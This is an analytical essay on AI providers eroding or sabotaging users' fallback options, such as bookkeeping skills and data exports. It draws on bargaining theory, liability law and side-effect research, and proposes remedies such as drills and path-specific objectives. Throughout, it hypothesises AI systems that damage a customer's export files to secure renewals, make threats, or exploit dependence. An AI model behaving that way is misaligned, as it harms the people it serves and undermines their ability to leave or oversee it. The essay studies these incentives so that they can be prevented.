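A better reply is that consent excuses a provider only for losses that the person choosing understood and bore, which excludes many of the losses in the table. The accountants at AccComp lost the skill after their managers chose the program. Ana may have subscribed before anyone could tell her what silent working would do to her. Each programmer who left the forum of 101 chose only for themselves but made things slightly worse for the other 100.

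### Dependence as an injury in itself

Ana's provider can demand the same price whether she forgot how to keep books or lost her files to sabotage. The philosopher Philip Pettit considers being this vulnerable to someone else a harm, even if nobody takes advantage of it.

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which understands freedom as not being subject to another's will. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one can interfere in someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In his view, anyone who can interfere more or less at will dominates the other person, even without interfering. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but lets the worker speak. In *Republican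 Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares this to a doorkeeper who can shut any door at his discretion, so that people need his permission to walk through even when all the doors are open.

Meta could already cut off WhatsApp users' access to Luzia and ChatGPT before October 2025. On Pettit's view, the problem began when Meta could do this at will, and a good remedy limits that power instead of only reversing one use of it. A provider that keeps Ana's books in a format no other program can read has a similar power over her, even if its managers are honest.

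Forgetting is different because it can happen without another agent. Pettit distinguishes a lack of capacity, which can come from illness or a natural obstacle, from subjection to someone's control. Ana's forgetting is a loss of capacity, but Pettit adds that some such losses are doubly objectionable because they make it easier for others to dominate the person. Once Ana can't manage alone, the provider can raise its price or threaten to cut her off. She then has the same complaint whether her fallback was eroded incidentally or degraded deliberately, and the remedy may be the same too. If she could easily move to a competing service, her provider would lose most of its power over her even if she never relearned bookkeeping.

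Pettit's account applies chiefly to basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs and communicating with others, and it allows for trivial penalties. Having to open a separate app to reach ChatGPT is probably trivial, while being unable to run a business without one supplier may not be. Pettit also holds that people lack the relevant power to interfere if they don't know they have the means. A provider would therefore begin to dominate its stuck customers only once it found out they were stuck.

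Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, thinks people have a more serious complaint against being ranked beneath another person. In his view, only individual humans can rank above or below one another, so Ana cannot be a software company's inferior. If he is right, her objection has to rest on something else, perhaps the worse terms she gets. An objection to those terms doesn't depend on any theory of freedom.

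### Losses without a culprit

Pettit's account still requires someone who holds the power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose most of their influence over society without any person or AI system scheming to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, competition will push firms and governments to use it, and they will have less reason to look after the people they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes.

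Skills can start to disappear before AI can replace them. Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to invest in learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes them more likely to need the AI. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that a remedy in one place can create dependence in another. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to rely on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Each AI system may follow its instructions exactly while this happens. A law that covered only deliberate sabotage would then hold no one liable, even though humanity's disagreement point had collapsed.

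Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so he expects conflict and reversals instead of a smooth decline. This is a fair warning against treating the argument as a forecast, since it is based on incentives and not on measurements of a decline already under way. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of that profit on influencing politics and public opinion.

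The six cases partly support both sides. Regulators and researchers fought back over WhatsApp and the Polish trains, as Jedlička would expect, and in both cases they had a company to fight. Stack Overflow's users protested against the company's data deals, but no comparable movement has brought the contributors back. Six cases chosen for their contrasts can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that people organise more easily when there is someone to blame. If so, losses without a culprit most need rules that don't depend on finding someone at fault.

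### Judging an AI without asking what it intended

Many laws make liability depend on what somebody intended. If an AI program has no intentions, a company might escape these laws by replacing an employee with one. Other rules already hold people liable regardless of what they intended, and *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes extending such rules to AI.

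Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to close this gap. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it could leave intention aside and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Either way, people and companies answer for the harm. The standard of care would depend on the program's role. A company that uses a program as a fiduciary (someone legally bound to put a client's interests first) would owe the highest standard, as a human fiduciary does.

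In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The rule protects the liberty of people who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of making an honest mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's programs have no such liberty to protect, so it isn't unfair to drop the requirement to prove a program's state of mind.

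Under the reasonable-care version, a court hearing Ana's complaint would ask whether a careful provider would have noticed that customers couldn't leave because the bookkeeping system worked without explaining itself, and whether a system that explained its entries would have been nearly as convenient. The court would not have to decide whether the system aimed to make her dependent.

The presumption of intention works less well for incidental erosion. Nearly every useful tool foreseeably reduces somebody's practice at something, and it would be absurd to treat a maker of pocket calculators like Tinley. The presumption better suits an act with hardly any purpose other than the harm, such as damaging only the files a customer wants to take to a competitor. For erosion, reasonable care is the better test because it weighs the lost skill against the tool's benefit.

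*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, argues that a novel or obscure chain of causes should not excuse a developer under US negligence law. The same reasoning applies fairly well to lost human fallbacks, where a provider might say it could not have foreseen exactly how its system made people dependent. A company that keeps whichever version of its system brings people back can foresee dependence, even if it can't predict which of the system's sentences will cause it.

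An objective standard, which holds every provider to what a careful one would have discovered, also removes an incentive to stay ignorant. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a product erodes its customers' skills. A study to find out costs the provider 1, a fix costs 4, and liability for the harm would be 10. If the law punishes only providers that knew, a provider that never runs the study pays nothing, while one that runs it can expect to pay 3 (the study plus half the cost of the fix). Under an objective standard, a provider that skips the study can expect to pay 5, so running it is cheaper.

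Ayres and Balkin limited their claim to the programs of 2024, and talking about an AI's aims is less strange now that agents write out plans to control a competitor. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making AI systems legal persons. A court could combine the two proposals. It could use reasonable care to decide whether the victim gets compensation, and evidence that the system or its managers had an aim to decide whether the company also deserves a penalty. That would respect the moral difference between sabotage and neglect without making Ana's compensation depend on it.

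### Who should answer

Someone has to provide compensation, and Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on why this may be difficult. The law has long treated some nonhuman things as persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but it has always dealt with them through human officeholders whom it could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position. The law firm Jones Walker, summarising Gervais and Nay, lists developers, deployers, integrators and users as candidates.

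Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, suggested placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. The provider is nearly always that party when a system's replies discourage users from leaving or its design hides its work, because the provider sets the reward used in training and can compare versions of the system.

The organisation that deploys a system is often better placed than its maker to keep staff in practice. The maker of AccComp's program had no authority to make accountants calculate depreciation by hand, but the accountants' managers did. Hospitals also have an obligation to patients, who had no say in how much their doctors came to rely on the AI. It is reasonable to expect an employer that saves money through automation to spend part of the savings on maintaining a human fallback.

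No single provider or employer can preserve a fallback that depends on everyone. One company could not have kept volunteers on Stack Overflow by behaving well, and a hospital that trains young doctors without AI takes on a burden while other hospitals share the benefit. The responsibility therefore falls to regulators and governments, which can fund a shared resource or require practice across a whole profession. They first need to know which fallbacks are disappearing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. Counting the people who can still do a critical job unaided would be more directly useful. Regulators can also neglect their duties, as the FAA did when it failed to find out how often pilots flew by hand.

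Users have some responsibility too, mostly for what they can see and control. Ana can keep backups and do a month's books by hand now and then. Many legal systems reduce a victim's compensation when the victim was partly at fault. In the earlier example, losing only her own fallback cost Ana 26.7 a year. If a court found her a quarter responsible for ignoring a clear warning, she would recover about 20 of that. It would be harsh, though, to reduce her compensation for failing to resist a design the provider had tested on a million people.

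### When a provider finds out

Once a provider learns that its product is eroding fallbacks, it can no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable. It is then knowingly choosing to keep the same design for each further month that it does so.

US law sometimes goes further and treats knowledge as intention. Ayres and Balkin cite a rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. If someone knows that an act is certain or substantially certain to cause a result and goes ahead anyway, the law treats them as if they had wanted that result. Read broadly, this rule would treat incidental erosion as deliberate degradation once the provider saw figures showing the erosion.

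That reading is probably too broad. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, and its data show that 5% of them lose the ability to work alone each year. It can be almost certain that about 5,000 people will be affected without knowing which ones. A car maker is equally certain that some buyers will die in its cars, but nobody concludes that it intends to kill them. A later edition of the *Restatement* therefore advises limiting the rule to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person or a small group. A provider that quietly disables a client's exports, knowing that the client has just lost its last competent bookkeeper, would be much closer to meeting the rule.

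For most providers, notice matters because it raises the standard of reasonable care. Published studies of similar products give a provider reason to test its own. If the test finds erosion, the provider should look for a less damaging design, and if one exists with few drawbacks, keeping the old one is hard to defend. If every alternative would make the product much worse, it may be enough to tell customers and the organisations that deploy the product, so that they can arrange practice or a substitute. A warning alone does not excuse a design that could easily have been better, as Ayres and Balkin note of product liability generally.

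Courts would need to apply the rule with some care. Anthropic, for example, supported and publicised a trial in which people who used AI learned less, so it had better notice of the risk than a competitor that ran no such trial. If courts used the study against Anthropic and excused the competitor, companies would soon stop doing such research, or at least stop publishing it. Courts can avoid this by holding the competitor to what it could have learned from the same study.

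### What each kind of law can reach

Fault-based liability, in which the victim has to prove carelessness or intent, already applies to AI companies. Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought one of the first cases to test it after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown negligence. It rejected his argument that OpenAI was at fault for operating ChatGPT while knowing that it could make mistakes. A customer who had lost a skill would face the same difficulty if they could show only that the provider knew of a general risk. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, the kind a lost fallback usually causes.

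Product liability removes the need to prove fault. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, including AI systems that run on the provider's own computers. It will cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A person who claims compensation has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires.

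Some of the directive's provisions suit losses that nobody planned. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. Claimants who face excessive technical difficulty, such as having to explain how an AI system works internally, may need to show only that a defect was likely.

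But the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not compensate people for lost skills or lost alternatives, and pure economic loss does not create liability by itself. The table applies these rules to losses like those in the six cases, assuming that the claimant can prove a defect and its effect.

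| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An accountant forgets how to do the work by hand | No, because loss of practice is not an injury |
| Programmers lose a forum that used to answer their questions | No, because a lost service is not on the list |
| A companion app causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, as personal injury |
| A system corrupts someone's family photos when they try to leave | Yes, unless they can get the photos back free of charge |
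| A system corrupts Ana's business accounts | No, because the data are professional |
| A railway loses income because its trains won't start | No, because only natural persons can claim |

A deskilled doctor might miss a growth on a day without AI, and the directive covers the kind of injury the patient would then have. But the patient would have to show that a defect in the AI system caused the injury, even though the system was switched off at the time. The directive also stops member states from setting stricter or looser rules within its scope, so a national parliament that wanted to compensate people for lost skills would have to use a different liability regime.

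Even generous compensation would arrive after the fallback had gone. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to prepare beforehand. A firm that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy and be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching regulatory requirements or harming its service to clients. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move its data to another supplier or bring the work back in-house. It must also document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically, and its contract must provide for an adequate transition period.

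These duties apply whether the supplier fails, raises its prices or sabotages the firm, so nobody has to establish intent before acting. Compulsory manual flying for pilots works the same way. The duties also fall on the organisation that uses the technology, which knows what it would need if the supplier disappeared.

Testing an exit plan matters more than documenting it. In 2014 AccComp could have written a respectable plan to go back to spreadsheets if it lost its fixed-asset program, but only a trial month on spreadsheets would have revealed that the accountants could no longer do the work. The Act does not expressly require staff to keep their manual skills, and a bank could meet its duties by arranging to switch to another AI supplier. That would protect it against one provider's price rises but would do little against a fault shared by both suppliers' systems. A hundred banks could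 also name the same supplier as their alternative, each having tested the switch on its own.

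## Whether participation constraints can tell the two apart

A participation constraint, like the exit plans that European banks have to keep, applies without anyone proving intent. For each principal *i* and each time *t*, it requires

*u*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) ≥ *d*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)

where *u* is what the principal gets from the arrangement and *d* is the current value of their fallback. Whether the constraint holds depends only on these two numbers. Two histories that lead to the same payoffs and the same fallbacks therefore always get the same verdict, whatever caused the decline.

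An auditor who had Ana's payoff and fallback for every month of the past three years still couldn't tell the two apart. A provider could make her export files slightly worse each month, so that her fallback fell at the same rate as it would through forgetting, and the records would be identical. A sudden drop would look more suspicious, but AccComp's managers also discovered their accountants' loss of skill all at once. To separate the cases, an auditor needs other information, such as what the system did or what Ana's fallback would have been if the system had behaved differently.

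The participation constraint can even make sabotage worthwhile. Suppose Ana gets 35 from the arrangement while her fallback is worth 40. She may stay because she is tied to a contract or doesn't realise how well she could do alone. The provider can satisfy the constraint by giving her 5 more or by making her fallback 5 worse. If sabotage reduces the provider's own payoff by less than 5, the provider does better by sabotaging her fallback.

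### Nash's account of threats

In Nash's 1953 paper, the parties choose what they will do to each other if talks fail. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) calls these variable threats, as opposed to the fixed threats of his 1950 paper. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the later version as a game in which each player picks an action to take if they disagree, and both then receive the Nash bargaining solution calculated from those actions. Nash showed that with two players, there is exactly one disagreement point at which neither can get a better deal by changing their threat.

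To see how this works, leave Ben out and suppose that Ana and the provider have 100 to divide. Each gets their fallback plus half of what remains, so Ana's share is

50 + (*d*<sub>Ana</sub> − *d*<sub>provider</sub>) / 2

and the provider gets the rest. If Ana can make 40 alone and the provider nothing, she gets 70 and the provider 30. Only the difference between the fallbacks matters, so a party gains from a threat that would hurt the other side more than itself.

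Suppose the provider threatens to corrupt Ana's files if she leaves. This would reduce her fallback from 40 to 10, and the resulting legal trouble would reduce the provider's by 5. The difference between their fallbacks narrows from 40 to 15, so Ana's share falls to 57.5 and the provider's rises to 42.5. Ana can make threats too. If she could publicise what happened, reducing her own fallback by a further 1 and the provider's by a further 6, her share would recover to 60.

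If they reach a deal, the provider never touches the files, so an inspector looking for damage would find none. Ana still gets more than the 40 she could once have made alone, so the participation constraint holds even if a regulator measures it from her old fallback. To find out what her fallback is really worth, the inspector would have to know how the provider would react if she left.

The provider's threat is weak because, once talks had failed, the provider would lose 5 and gain nothing by carrying it out. Kuhn and colleagues explain that Nash's cooperative games allow players to make irrevocable threats, which is a strong assumption for a software company dealing with one small business. It is more reasonable when the company deals with thousands of customers and wants a reputation for carrying out its threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining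 With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AI systems might also be able to make credible commitments that people cannot, for instance by changing their own training.

Nash's theory explains why a provider might want to threaten Ana's fallback, but it doesn't imply that the threat is wrong. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the related point that extortion can have the same basic payoffs as ordinary bargaining. Giving in to an extortionist encourages other people to try extortion, while a successful trade encourages more trade, but the payoffs of a single deal don't show this difference. If Ana accepts worse terms because she is out of practice, other providers learn that such customers pay more, whereas if she accepts them because of a threat, they learn that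 threats work.

### What bargaining protects in Mohseni's model

Ana's deal under threat still gives her more than her old fallback, but people in Mohseni's model can end up with less than they had before AI. He sets that baseline at 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, on a scale where no amount of resources can reach 1. If people would lose half of that baseline when talks fail, their disagreement payoff is about 0.32, and a participation constraint based on current fallbacks guarantees them no more than that.

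Mohseni also proves that, wherever the two sides reach an agreement, the human share never rises as people's loss from disagreement grows. For example, suppose people would get 50 under one deal and 60 under another. If their fallback is 40, the second deal doubles their gain from 10 to 20. If their fallback is 0, it increases their gain by only a fifth, from 50 to 60. The Nash solution picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, so when people's fallback is lower, the extra 10 counts for less against its cost to the AI.

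Mohseni assumes that people lose something when bargaining fails and that this loss grows as AI becomes more capable. He acknowledges that the model does not derive this growth. If people lost nothing, their disagreement payoff would equal what they had before AI, and the participation constraint would protect that baseline.

### Using the old fallbacks

An obvious fix is to use what Ana and Ben could do before they came to rely on the system as the baseline. There are at least two ways to do this, and the table shows the results of two after both fallbacks have fallen to 0. Before the decline, the split was 53.3 for Ana, 33.3 for Ben and 13.3 for the provider.

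| Rule | Ana gets | Ben gets | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the current fallbacks | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Guarantee Ana at least her old 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Bargain as if the fallbacks were still 40, 20 and 0 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |

With the guarantee, Ana gets 40, and Ben and the provider split the remaining 60 equally. The provider still gets 16.7 more than it did before the decline, so it would benefit from making Ana's fallback worse. Half of what the guarantee adds to Ana's share comes out of Ben's, even though he did nothing to her. Guaranteeing Ben his old 20 as well would change nothing, because he already gets more than that. If only Ana's fallback declines, the guarantee doesn't affect the split until that fallback has fallen by half. By then her share has fallen from 53.3 to 40, and the provider's has risen from 13.3 to 20.

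Bargaining from the old fallbacks restores the original split exactly. The provider then gains nothing from a decline, whether it causes one or merely waits for it. The rule therefore removes the motive without anyone having to identify it, which is an advantage over trying to judge each case.

But Ana and Ben can no longer enforce the rule by walking away, because they would get nothing. If the provider insists on 33.3, they are better off accepting. A court or regulator would have to make the provider take 13.3, and would need a reliable record of what the fallbacks used to be. Ana would have reason to exaggerate hers, since each extra unit she claimed would earn her two thirds of a unit a year, and the provider would have reason to dispute her figure. They would find it easier to agree on a figure at the start, while Ana could still show what she can do.

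Enforcement is harder still at the scale of humanity. Mohseni notes that laws could keep people above their baseline after they have lost their leverage over AI, but someone or something would have to enforce those laws. If the enforcer is another AI, its attitude to people matters, and if it is a constraint built into the first AI, that constraint is a form of alignment. Mohseni therefore recommends arranging commitments while people can still halt the transition to more independent AI, because later they would have to bargain for them from a weaker position.

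Old fallbacks can also become unreasonable baselines. If the tax office abolished a form that Ana used to fill in by hand, part of her skill would lose its value whatever the provider did, but the rule would still make the provider pay for it. If the arrangement's total value fell to 50 a year, it could not cover old fallbacks of 60, even though all three parties would be better off sharing the 50 than getting nothing. Ana also receives the same amount under the rule whether or not she keeps in practice, which removes one of her reasons to practise. Mohseni uses life before AI as the baseline because he is testing the hope that people will be better off than they were then. He does not claim it is the right standard, and accepts that a standard of fair division would lead to different judgments of some outcomes.

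### Splitting the loss with two baselines

A provider might reasonably accept responsibility for the damage it did but not for everything that Ana forgot. Dividing the loss requires a second baseline, namely what her fallback would be worth if she had used a system that did not interfere with it. The following figures are an invented illustration, not a measurement:

| Situation | Value of Ana's fallback |
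|---|---|
| She never used an AI system | 40 |
| She used a system that did not interfere with her fallback | 25 |
| She used the actual system | 10 |

Ana's fallback has fallen by 30, from 40 to 10. The first 15, from 40 to 25, is erosion that she would have suffered with any such system, and the remaining 15 is degradation. If the provider had to make up only the degradation, bargaining would start from a fallback of 25 for Ana instead of 10 or 40.

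Only the 10 describes something that happened. The 40 might come from old records, but the 25 describes a system Ana never used, and people can disagree about how that system would behave. A consumer group might compare the actual system with one that explains every entry and get 25. The provider might compare it with an ordinary silent system, which would have left her at 12. Erosion would then account for 28 of the loss and degradation for only 2, although nothing about Ana or her software has changed.

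*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) defines interference for AI agents that disrupt their surroundings. It assumes that an agent should depart from a default course of action, such as doing nothing, only to complete its current task, and it counts a departure for any other purpose as interference. To test for an incentive to interfere, the paper removes the reward for the current task and checks whether the agent can earn more of its remaining reward by departing from the default than by following it.

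Krakovna and colleagues wrote this test for rewards that researchers add to an agent's main goal, but it can also be applied to a reward for renewals. Suppose Ana's system earns nothing for keeping her books but still earns a reward when she renews. If damaging her export files would raise that reward, the system has an incentive to interfere. The test is less useful for silent working, which may be why Ana loses her skill. Silent working is a way of doing the task, so it can't be observed once the task is removed.

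Omissions are also difficult to classify. Suppose a rival changes its file format and the provider never updates its export tool, so Ana can no longer move her books. The loss is degradation if a non-interfering provider would have updated the tool, but erosion if such a provider may leave old features alone. The answer depends on what the provider owed Ana, which a contract or law has to settle before anyone can calculate the baseline. Otherwise a provider could avoid responsibility by letting every route out of its product break through neglect.

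Causes can combine so that no division is obviously right. Suppose that damaging the files of an Ana who had kept her skills would have cost her only 5, because she could have rebuilt her accounts from bank statements. Her fallback would then have been 35. Starting from 40, one can subtract the forgetting first and the damage second, or the other way round:

| Order | Loss from forgetting | Loss from damaged files |
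|---|---|---|
| Forgetting first | 15 | 15 |
| Damage first | 25 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 20 | 10 |

The average is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. It treats both causes alike, which is neat but may not be fair. If the provider damaged the files knowing that Ana was out of practice, there is a good case for holding it responsible for the full 15, because that is the difference its act made to her in that condition. Using the Shapley value would excuse the provider from a third of that because of a weakness its own product helped to create.

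The split can also change over time. Suppose the provider blocks exports to the only rival service Ana could use, and the rival goes bankrupt a year later for unrelated reasons. The block makes her fallback 15 worse during the first year, but makes no difference after the bankruptcy, when she would have had no rival to move to anyway. A regulator that measured the loss only in the second year would find no degradation, while applying the first year's figure indefinitely would blame the provider for losses caused by the bankruptcy. The non-interfering baseline therefore has to be a forecast that someone keeps updating.

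Even a perfect forecast would not show whether the provider intended the loss, because a careless update could also have caused the 15 that counts as degradation.

### Comparing a system with doing nothing

AI researchers have tried to build a baseline of this kind into an agent's reward. For example, a robot crossing a room might break a vase because its instructions didn't mention the vase. Researchers can compare the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing, and reduce its reward for the difference. They then don't have to list everything the robot should leave alone.

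*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), also by Krakovna and colleagues, measures the difference by how easily the agent could still reach various states of the world. The longer a state would take to reach, the lower its score. If the discount is 10% a day, a state two days away scores 0.81 and one four days away scores 0.66. An irreversible change, such as breaking a vase, reduces some scores to zero.

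Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli used a related method in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Systems* (2020). They penalised an agent when its actions, compared with doing nothing, changed how well it could pursue some other goal. In a simulated grid world, basing the penalty on a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects.

These methods measure what the agent could do rather than what Ana could do. A bookkeeping system can always finish the books in ten minutes, so its score stays high while she forgets how to do them. The methods still seem relevant to fallbacks, since "how many days would it take to finish the books without the system?" is close to a reachability question. But researchers would have to measure Ana's abilities, which requires a model of how she learns and forgets.

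With that change, the comparison would detect erosion and degradation together. If the system did nothing, Ana would do the books herself and keep her fallback of 40, so the whole loss of 30 would count against the system. Under a heavy penalty, the system might refuse to do any bookkeeping to avoid causing the loss, while under a light one it would do the bookkeeping despite the loss and also carry out any sabotage that was profitable enough.

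Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when the system has a duty to act. Suppose Ana asks for an export and the system ignores her. The system has matched the baseline, so it isn't penalized, even though she can't leave. Changing the baseline to "answer reasonable requests" would fix this case, but the designers would then have to decide which requests are reasonable, which is the same problem as deciding which omissions count as interference.

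The choice of starting point matters too. If researchers compare the present with a world in which the agent never acted, they may give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. A robot that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt might put it back, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise method avoids this by making a fresh comparison at each action. For Ana, it would compare one day of using the system with one day of doing the books by hand. If she loses 30 over 250 working days, each day accounts for only 0.12. The penalties would still add up, but anyone who ignored small daily effects would miss the whole decline.

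An agent can also go too far in preserving options. Krakovna and colleagues found that rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible could give it an incentive to take food away from a person who was about to eat it, since the food might be needed later. A system rewarded for preserving Ana's fallback might similarly nag her to practise, or discourage her from selling an old accounting program she no longer wanted. People are entitled to give up a skill, so the system would need a way to distinguish her choices from its own influence on them.

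### Ignoring gains made through the fallback

Designers can change what the system gains instead of adding the penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system so that it gets no credit for rewards it earns by influencing "delicate" parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what its value should be and easy for a system to cause harm by manipulating it. Ana's fallback is a fairly good candidate, because nobody can say exactly how much bookkeeping she ought to remember, and a provider could profit from her forgetting it.

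The method calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action. The table shows the effect for Ana's system, adding a third option to the earlier invented figures for renewals, in which the system also damages her export files. The last column holds her fallback at 40, the value it would have if the system explained its work.

| What the system does | Her fallback afterwards | Actual chance of renewal | Chance if her fallback stayed at 40 |
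|---|---|---|---|
| Explains its work | 40 | 70% | 70% |
| Works silently | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Works silently and damages exports | 10 | 95% | 74% |

A system trained on actual renewals would damage the files, because that gives it a 95% chance of renewal. A system trained on the last column would not, because damaging the files slightly annoys Ana and the system is not rewarded for trapping her. It would still work silently, so her fallback would drop to 20 as a side effect. Unlike the participation constraint, the method treats the two kinds of loss differently, but it prevents only the loss that the system would have caused in order to keep her.

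Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Human skills are less robust than such a box, as AccComp's accountants found.

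A toy experiment in the paper shows another gap. An agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new method takes the long path, because it calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

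In the experiment this is sensible, since staying off the path would not help the person. It is more troubling in Ana's case, because a pricing system that never tried to make her dependent might still raise her price as soon as it detected that she had become so. The method removes only the incentive to cause a decline, so a provider that also wanted to keep the system from exploiting one would have to stop it from basing prices on how easily a customer could leave.

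Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommenders to win users' loyalty through good service. The new objective slowed the change in users' interests with almost no loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, slowed the change at first but eventually led to more change because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

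Users' interests still changed with the new objective, and they changed somewhat even when a program picked articles at random, because seeing any article makes the simulated users more interested in its topic. Using the random program as a control group and comparing it with a recommender trained on the new objective gives a rough idea of how much change comes from accurate recommendations. Comparing that recommender with an ordinary one shows how much the incentive adds. These comparisons repeat the two-baseline split in a simulation where the researchers could run every version and knew all the rules.

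This is much harder with real customers. To calculate the last column of the table, the provider has to know how Ana would respond to a silent system if she had the skills that an explaining system would have given her. No experiment can put her in both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues note that, except for effects over a single time step, identifying such figures takes a simulation or further assumptions as well as experiments. They suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate part would have developed. The best is to simulate a default policy that people trust. If that is impossible, designers can assume a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, such as a skill fading by a tenth each year, or hold it at its current value.

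The designers also need a correct causal diagram and a way to observe the delicate part, and they have to make a moral decision about what that part includes. If they included Ana's bookkeeping skill but forgot her export files, the system could still gain by damaging the files. If the company then chose between finished versions by counting actual renewals, as in the monthly trials, it would restore the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in their news-site experiment by using the corrected score to decide which copies to keep. A company would have to correct its trial results in the same way, and an outsider would need access to its training and selection methods to check that it had.

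### Requiring a fallback that works

Regulators can avoid much of this by setting a minimum for the fallback itself:

*d*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) ≥ *m*<sub>i</sub>

where *m* is the lowest level they consider acceptable. The participation constraint becomes easier to meet as a fallback gets worse, whereas this rule becomes harder to meet. A provider could not comply with it by corrupting Ana's files, and paying her more would not excuse a fallback that no longer worked.

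The FAA's requirement that pilots practice manual flying is a rule of this kind. For Ana, a drill might mean doing one month's books by hand every year and moving a copy of her accounts to a rival service, then checking that both sets of figures are correct. The drill would detect a decline whether it came from forgetting, neglect or sabotage. It would also reveal a damaged export file while she still had a working system, and the practice would help restore her skill.

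Someone has to choose the minimum, and it should not cover everything people used to be able to do. A day of drills each year may be worthwhile for Ana if her fallback protects her from a large price rise. Making her practise long division in case her calculator fails would be a waste. Hospitals and power stations have stronger reasons for a high minimum because other people depend on them during a failure.

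Drills also have to resemble a real departure. If the provider or its AI system can detect when Ana is practising, it can make sure her exports work that day. Running drills unannounced makes this harder, as does using ordinary accounts instead of a standard example that the provider has seen before. Some conditions are still difficult to reproduce. Ana may be able to move her books in a quiet month with the provider's help desk available, but not in the week before a tax deadline after the provider has cut her off.

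A failed drill establishes that the fallback is too weak but not why. For that, one needs a control group. Suppose a regulator randomly assigns 600 new customers to three equal groups. One group keeps its books by hand, one uses a reference version that explains its work and exports files reliably, and one uses the provider's normal version. After a year, everyone does the same drill. The results might look like this:

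| Group | Customers who pass |
|---|---|
| Books by hand | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Reference version | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Normal version | 120 of 200 (60%) |

In this invented trial, using any such system lowers the pass rate by 15 percentage points, and using the provider's version lowers it by another 15. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start. Chance could still shift either gap by seven to nine points in each direction, and with only 20 customers in each group it could shift the second gap by nearly 30. A regulator could therefore run such a trial for a product with thousands of users but not for a system built for one railway.

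The trial estimates the two baselines for customers on average, so it can't show how much of Ana's own loss was degradation. It also depends on the reference version, which the regulator has to choose and somebody has to build. Few businesses would agree to keep their books by hand for a year, and some of those that did would probably use an AI system anyway, like the participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. The regulator could drop the group working by hand and compare only the two versions. This would still show how much the provider's design adds to the loss, but not how much people lose by using AI at all.

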